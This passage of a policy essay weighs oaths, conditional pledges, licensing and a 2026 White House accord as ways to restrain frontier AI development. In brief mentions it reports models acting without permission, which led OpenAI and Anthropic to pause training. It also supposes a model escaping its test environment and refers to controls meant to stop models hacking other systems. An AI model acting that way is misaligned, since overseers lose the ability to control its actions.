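The survey counts against the idea that taking an oath, at least as a single event, forms a professional identity. But people are poor judges of what has influenced them, and a half-forgotten ceremony may still have shaped a doctor's sense of right and wrong. In a 2016 Medscape poll cited in *A Revised Hippocratic Oath for the Era of Digital Health*, 70% of respondents aged 65 or over called the oath meaningful, compared with 39% of those under 34. Either doctors come to value the oath more as they practise, or newer generations value it less, and a single poll can't show which.

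Critics also point to abuses by doctors. From 1932 to 1972, doctors of the US Public Health Service observed about 400 black men with syphilis in Alabama and left them untreated, even after penicillin had become the standard cure. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered more than 200 of his patients. These cases show that a profession with an oath can still contain murderers and tolerate cruelty for decades. We can't infer from them how many other abuses the oath prevented, because nobody keeps a record of the orders that doctors refused. Gamble (2019) found that oaths became almost universal in North American medical schools only during the twentieth century, so some of the Alabama doctors may never have sworn one.

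A fair test of a medical oath would need similar doctors who had not sworn one, and the United States has hardly any. Researchers could compare the disciplinary records of graduates from British schools with and without an oath, although schools like Cambridge, which has its own declaration, would make the comparison less clear. Dossabhoy and colleagues, who want schools to keep the oath, call its effect on students' ethics "unknown".

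### If one researcher refuses, another takes the job

An oath could change what a researcher does without changing the outcome. If she turns down a project, her employer can give it to somebody else, perhaps somebody less careful. This replaceability objection troubles people inside the laboratories more than the symbolic one does. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, asked his former colleagues whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'". Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said companies keep building partly out of fear of less responsible competitors.

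The objection is too strong if it assumes that replacing a researcher costs nothing. Companies compete hard for a small number of leading researchers, and if many people refuse a kind of work, it gets slower and more expensive. But a single refusal rarely stops a project, whether it comes from a researcher or a company. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and others signed military contracts similar to the one Google agreed in April, which lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful purpose". Only Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon ordered the military to stop using its products. More than 600 Google employees had protested against Google's deal. Critics said the deal could lead to autonomous weapons, which Google DeepMind had pledged not to support.

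### The conditional pledge

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a 2026 proposal on the forum LessWrong, tries to answer the objection with a conditional pledge, which takes effect only once a stated number of other people have made it. The author took the idea partly from biologists who agreed to stop working towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

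Organisers would first survey employees at the leading laboratories to learn whether they would sign any version of the pledge and what holds them back. If enough were willing, they would open a secure website where employees could sign. Each signatory would promise to stop work on making AI models more capable for at least K months, provided that at least N employees of every listed laboratory had signed. Signatories could take leave, walk out, or keep working but do only safety research. The seven laboratories provisionally listed are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The website would show how many people had signed at each one without naming the laboratories, and would keep signatories' names secret until the pledge took effect.

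In an invented example, N is 50, K is three months, and the seven laboratories have 120, 110, 90, 80, 60, 55 and 49 signatories. The total is 564, but the last laboratory is one short, so nobody has to stop capability work and all the names stay secret. When one more person signs there, all seven laboratories have at least 50 signatories. The website then publishes all 565 names, and each signatory owes three months away from capability work. The last person's signature therefore commits 564 others as well as herself, whereas resigning would have removed only her.

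Only the laboratory with the fewest signatories matters, so another signature at the one with 120 would have changed nothing. A single laboratory can therefore block the scheme, and the laboratories most likely to do so are in China, where researchers may face government scrutiny and consequences worse than losing a job. The organisers could drop the Chinese laboratories, but then the people who stopped would be giving those laboratories time to catch up.

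The threshold N is also hard to choose. If the seven laboratories in the example had 10,000 capability researchers between them, fewer than 6% would stop, and managers could move others onto the urgent work. A higher threshold would slow the companies more but be harder to reach. Researchers also matter less as AI does more of the research. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. One commenter on the proposal suggested that progress may depend more on resources than on researchers, and the author conceded that researchers may be losing their chance to have a major impact.

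The condition solves only part of the problem of trust. It reassures a researcher who would stop if her rivals did, but it does less about one who wants her rivals to stop while she carries on, because once the threshold is reached, the only pressure on her to keep her word is that her name has been published. Immigrants risk more than others, since workers on H-1B visas who lose their jobs have 60 days to find a new sponsor, less than the three months in the example. The organisers would also have to check that signatories really work at the laboratories without alerting their employers, and the author has no risk-free way to do this.

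The author argues that the public counts would be useful even if the pledge never took effect, because they would prove that researchers will accept a personal sacrifice. That is doubtful, because a person who expects the count to stay below the threshold can sign without expecting to give up much. The author also says that failing to find enough signatories would strengthen the case for government regulation by showing that researchers are reluctant to act, which means almost any outcome would count as a success.

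The counts could still correct people's mistaken belief that they are alone. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees made a similar point earlier in 2026 in a joint letter about military AI, writing that the pressure on their companies works only if "none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

### *Pacing the Frontier*

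In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. It warns that AI could soon automate AI research and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to control them. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The statement is much easier to sign than an oath or pledge, because the signatories don't promise to refuse any work and don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

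The signatories also say they turned to governments because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. This is the replaceability objection applied to companies. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape the wording. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the letter for separating preparation from an immediate slowdown, which let people sign even if they disagreed about whether a slowdown is needed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the letter understated the danger.

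The signatures give a rough idea of how a conditional pledge might fare. An early count that Mowshowitz reproduces has 546 from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its DeepMind laboratory, or about 10%, 3% and 2% of their staff. He also noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. If the same people had signed the LessWrong pledge with a threshold of 50, those three companies would have passed easily, but xAI would probably have kept it from taking effect. Although OpenAI and Anthropic supported the text, 267 of the 1,134 signatories are anonymous in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from 28 July. Fewer people would presumably sign a promise to stop work.

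Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission, partly in response to growing concern among researchers. But on 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Its chief scientist and chief research officer had signed the statement a month earlier, though neither had promised not to train such a model.

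## What it would take to enforce an oath

According to the enforcement objection, an oath is worth little when nobody can investigate or punish a breach. A doctor who harms a patient through carelessness can lose the right to practise, and the patient can sue her, whether or not she ever recited the Hippocratic Oath. An AI practitioner cannot be struck off, because there is no register of AI practitioners. Her employer can fire her, but her employer may be the one who told her to break the oath.

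### How AI development differs from medicine

The best-known version of this comparison is Brent Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). By then, companies, governments and others had produced at least 84 sets of ethical principles for AI, many of them close to the principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, argued that medical principles work because of the supports around them, four of which AI development lacks.

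Doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, and the law requires doctors to put the patient's interests first. An AI developer works for a company whose interests may conflict with those of its users, and she owes the users no comparable duty. Medicine has a long history of argument about what a good doctor does, while AI practitioners come from many fields and have no shared account of good practice. Hospitals have ethics committees, review procedures and past cases that help staff apply a principle to a particular patient. A developer who wants to make a system "fair" has to choose among rival definitions, often without such help. Medicine also has licensing boards and malpractice law to hold doctors accountable.

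Mittelstadt was writing about principles, but his argument applies equally to oaths. AI development might still acquire the same supports, since medicine once lacked most of them too. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, describes American medicine in the nineteenth century, when perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write and surgeons who dropped their instruments picked them up and kept operating. A wave of malpractice suits pushed doctors to seek licensing laws and longer training. On this account, a young field with no agreed standards has more reason to organise itself as a profession, because other fields developed their standards by organising.

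### Compulsory oaths and punishable breaches

People who call for an enforceable oath often conflate whether a person must swear it with whether anyone who breaks it faces consequences. Existing schemes include both mandatory and voluntary oaths, and each kind exists with and without penalties.

| Promise | Must people make it? | What can follow from a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Student Pugwash pledge | No | No formal penalty |
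| French doctoral oath | Yes, on earning a doctorate | No penalty under the oath itself |
| ACM code of ethics | Only if they join the society | Loss of membership |
| Dutch bankers' oath | Yes, to work at a bank | Training, a reprimand, a fine or a temporary ban |

Since 2023, France has required new PhDs in every discipline, including machine learning, to swear an oath once the jury has passed their thesis. They promise to maintain integrity in their methods and results throughout their careers, whatever sector they work in. The oath would forbid a machine learning researcher to falsify a safety test, but not to help release a model that had failed one. The rules set no penalty for breaking the oath, although a researcher who fabricates data may still face an ordinary misconduct inquiry.

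Joining the ACM, whose code made no detectable difference to programmers' answers, is voluntary, but members accept the code when they join, and the society can expel those who violate it. Expulsion may embarrass a developer, but she can keep working because employers don't require membership. The penalty would matter only if she needed the society's approval to do her job.

### The Dutch bankers' oath

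Bankers in the Netherlands must take an oath and can be punished for breaking it. The government introduced the oath to restore trust in banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Board members have had to take it since 2013, and everyone else who works at a Dutch bank, about 90,000 people at the time, since April 2015. They promise to act with integrity and care, to balance the interests of customers, shareholders, employees and society, and to put the customer's interests first. They may swear by God or make a secular affirmation. They also agree to a code of conduct and disciplinary rules, which make the oath enforceable.

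An independent foundation, Stichting Tuchtrecht Banken, handles complaints, which can come from customers, colleagues or the bank itself. Its director investigates and can drop the case, settle it or take it to a disciplinary committee. The committee can order training, issue a reprimand, impose a fine of up to €25,000 or ban the person from working in banking for up to three years. Either side can appeal.

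In any year, the foundation disciplines far fewer than one in a hundred of the people who have sworn the oath. Typical cases involve an employee who looked up an acquaintance's account out of curiosity or forged a customer's signature. These are individual acts that leave a record and that the bank also wants to stop. The system has dealt much less with a bank's collective decisions, such as selling a profitable product that is bad for customers. Most of the harms that worry people who propose AI oaths come from collective decisions, since a company decides together to train or release a model.

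Weitzel and Kirchler tested the promise itself in a field study, *The Banker's oath and financial advice* (2023). They found that Dutch bankers reminded of the oath gave more weight to the client's interests when advising. This fits the result of the tax game and extends it to professionals facing a conflict of interest familiar from their work. But the study can't show how bankers behave when nobody reminds them, or what the disciplinary system adds, because everyone in the study was already subject to that system.

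Copying the Dutch scheme would be harder in AI. Banks need a licence to operate, so the state could apply the oath to their employees by placing a duty on the banks. AI companies generally need no such licence, so a government would have to license the companies or the engineers.

### Sharma's proposal for licensed engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma proposes licensing engineers and making AI engineering a profession like medicine or law. The promise to do no harm would be the guiding principle of a system with legal force, rather than mainly a ceremony.

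Anyone who builds commercial AI products would need a licence, which would require completing standardised training and showing competence. Degrees in AI would include compulsory courses in safety, security and ethics. People in research laboratories and open-source communities would not need a licence, because they don't offer a product to the public, just as a doctor who studies treatments in a laboratory isn't practising medicine.

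Under Sharma's proposal, Congress would create a federal licensing board that includes engineers and members of the public. The board would decide which activities count as AI engineering. Training a model would count, but Sharma leaves open whether compiling the training data or testing the model should. She prefers to let a board answer such questions because it could revise its answers and create lesser licences for simpler work, as medicine has done for nurse practitioners.

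The board and professional associations would then write standards for both technical and ethical decisions. Sharma's model is the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years on one edition, testing drafts in the field and inviting public criticism. She calls existing standards for AI, including the ACM's code, "threadbare" by comparison. Standards this detailed would answer much of the objection that an oath is too vague, because an engineer would consult a rule on auditing training data, for example, instead of a promise to benefit humanity.

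Colleagues and members of the public could report an engineer to the board, which would investigate and hold hearings. The board could revoke or suspend her licence, restrict her to certain work, fine her or send her back for training. To deal with harms that many people help to cause, Sharma borrows a principle from civil engineering. In 1981 two walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The engineer in charge argued that each engineer was responsible for his own part of the design, but the professional body's conduct committee held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would likewise hold whoever gives final approval to an AI product responsible for everything from the choice of data to the last safety test.

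Licensing would also make it easier to sue engineers for malpractice. American courts have generally refused to recognise "computer malpractice", partly because programmers have no licensing laws or enforceable code of ethics. A federal court reasoned in 1992 that clients may place special trust in professionals because a code and a licence hold them to higher standards, and that this trust is unwarranted without them. If engineers were licensed, strangers harmed by a product could sue them, and engineers could not avoid this liability by contract. They would also gain some protection, since courts would judge them by their profession's customary practice rather than a jury's hindsight.

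The right to refuse is the part of the proposal closest to an oath, and through it the association that disciplines engineers would also protect them. A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would mean treating them negligently. Sharma reasons that if the profession prohibited the open release of highly capable models, Meta could not force its engineers to release one. In October 2026 she told Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*, that engineers could then "dissent from a top-down order without having to resign", because they could say the order conflicted with professional standards.

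If the standards forbade approving a model that failed its safety tests, the engineer whose managers want to release one could cite the rule. Her managers would then have to find another licensed engineer to approve it, and that engineer would risk the same penalty. This answers the replaceability objection better than an oath can, because the rule binds her replacement too. It works somewhat like the conditional pledge, in that nobody has to refuse alone, but it doesn't depend on finding enough volunteers.

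Whether an oath protects someone who refuses work depends on how clearly it forbids that work. Grace Pierce, an American doctor at a drug company, opposed testing a medicine that contained a large amount of saccharin, then a suspected cause of cancer. She said that continuing would violate her Hippocratic Oath. The company took her off the project, and she resigned and sued. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that a professional code can sometimes protect an employee from dismissal. But although Pierce was a licensed doctor with a sincere objection, she lost because the oath was too general to contain a clear rule against the research. An AI engineer who relied on a promise to act with humility would probably do no better.

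### Objections to licensing

The exemption for research creates a problem at the companies where an oath might matter most. A frontier laboratory trains and tests a model long before anyone buys it, and the model can do harm during that time if it escapes its test environment. If the people who train it count as researchers, they need no licence until the product team takes over. Sharma would let the board decide which jobs need a licence. That is sensible for borderline jobs, but the board can't include work that the statute exempts. The proposal would then miss many of the researchers for whom people have written oaths.

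AI systems are also doing more of the engineering themselves, and a board can't usefully discipline them by suspending a licence. Sharma's rule about final approval handles this better than a rule about who wrote the code, because a person can be responsible for approving work they didn't write. But that person could hardly answer for a system in good faith without time to examine it.

The industry could also capture the board. Licensed professions have often used their boards to keep competitors out and to go easy on their own members, and Sharma acknowledges that state medical boards underenforce their standards, partly for lack of money. Her remedies are generous funding, open proceedings, as many outsiders as practising engineers on the board, and a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to enforce the standards. These would help, but they depend on a government that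 she elsewhere describes as slow, short of expertise and prone to favour technology companies. The outsiders on the board would also be short of expertise, and would often have to rely on engineers from the companies they were supposed to oversee.

Critics also say licensing makes it harder for newcomers to enter a profession. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Sharma agrees that some of these requirements are indefensible, but argues that licensing makes sense where customers can't judge the quality of a service and mistakes hurt other people. She adds that an engineer could take her licence with her and use it to win investors for a start-up, whereas licensing companies or models would favour large firms. Licensing engineers does seem better for newcomers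 than licensing companies, but compared with having no licence at all, a compulsory degree would still keep out self-taught programmers, who have always been common in software.

Companies might also move the work abroad. Sharma addresses this only indirectly in Gosier's interview, saying that the United States won't slow down AI development unless its competitors agree to do the same, since comparably powerful models are coming out of China. The same reasoning applies to licensing if it makes American development slower or more expensive. A government could reduce the incentive to leave by requiring a licensed engineer to approve every product sold in the country, wherever its developers work. But it would have little power over a foreign model that people can download for free.

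The most serious objection is that licensing shifts the blame from companies to their employees. An engineer doesn't set the release date or decide how much to spend on testing. A company that needed a signature could ask the employee least able to refuse, perhaps an immigrant whose visa depends on the job, and let her take the blame if the product failed. Sharma replies that employers would probably pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do, and share the liability, which would give them reasons not to put staff in that position. But insurance wouldn't restore a lost licence. Mittelstadt thought that developers of high-risk AI might need licences too, but he also wanted to shift attention from professional ethics to the ethics of organisations. The two measures are compatible if the law punishes a company that gives an improper order at least as severely as the engineer who obeys it.

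Sharma told Gosier that creating a profession is "not a quick fix, like passing a law that AI engineers need licenses". Engineers would first need ways to meet, share information and develop common standards across companies. If a licensing law passed before those standards existed, the licensing board could punish engineers, but there would be little agreement about what counts as misconduct.

### The White House accord

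The American government took another route on 29 September 2026 and asked the companies for a promise. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the signatories: President Donald Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, Trump published the text that day as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", "Super Intelligence" being his preferred term for AI.

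The accord sets out four voluntary steps centred on internal controls, outside audits and oversight by directors. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the controls should monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that oversight staff should have enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems. An independent auditor will assess whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board will review the findings. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

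These commitments are easier to check than most of the promises in the AI oaths. A company either has an outside auditor or it doesn't, although the word "robust" leaves it free to decide how strict its controls should be. A company could carry out all four steps and still release a dangerous model, because the steps as reported don't specify what it must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

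Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to Duball, the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump said the executives would be "policing each other" because their companies were at stake, as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the effort, and promised to name someone to oversee the agreement. On 13 October Hiscott and Hendrycks still described the commitments as voluntary. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and according to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

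Rivals have a motive to expose each other's failures, but they can't see inside each other's laboratories, and each may prefer that nobody look too closely at its own. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the competitive race would reduce the risks. Existing law may help a little. Duball noticed that Trump's list of agencies that could deal with bad actors left out the FTC, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company might therefore face a penalty for falsely telling customers it had carried out the audits, even though breaking the accord carries no penalty.

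A researcher's oath is also binding only in conscience, but it binds the person who swears it, even after she changes jobs. The executives signed the accord for their companies, and their successors will inherit a promise they did not make. The accord covers procedures and places no obligations on individual engineers. If an engineer at one of the six companies believes her managers are ignoring the auditor, she has made no promise under the accord to speak up. If they tell her to carry on, it gives her no licence to lose and no rule to cite.
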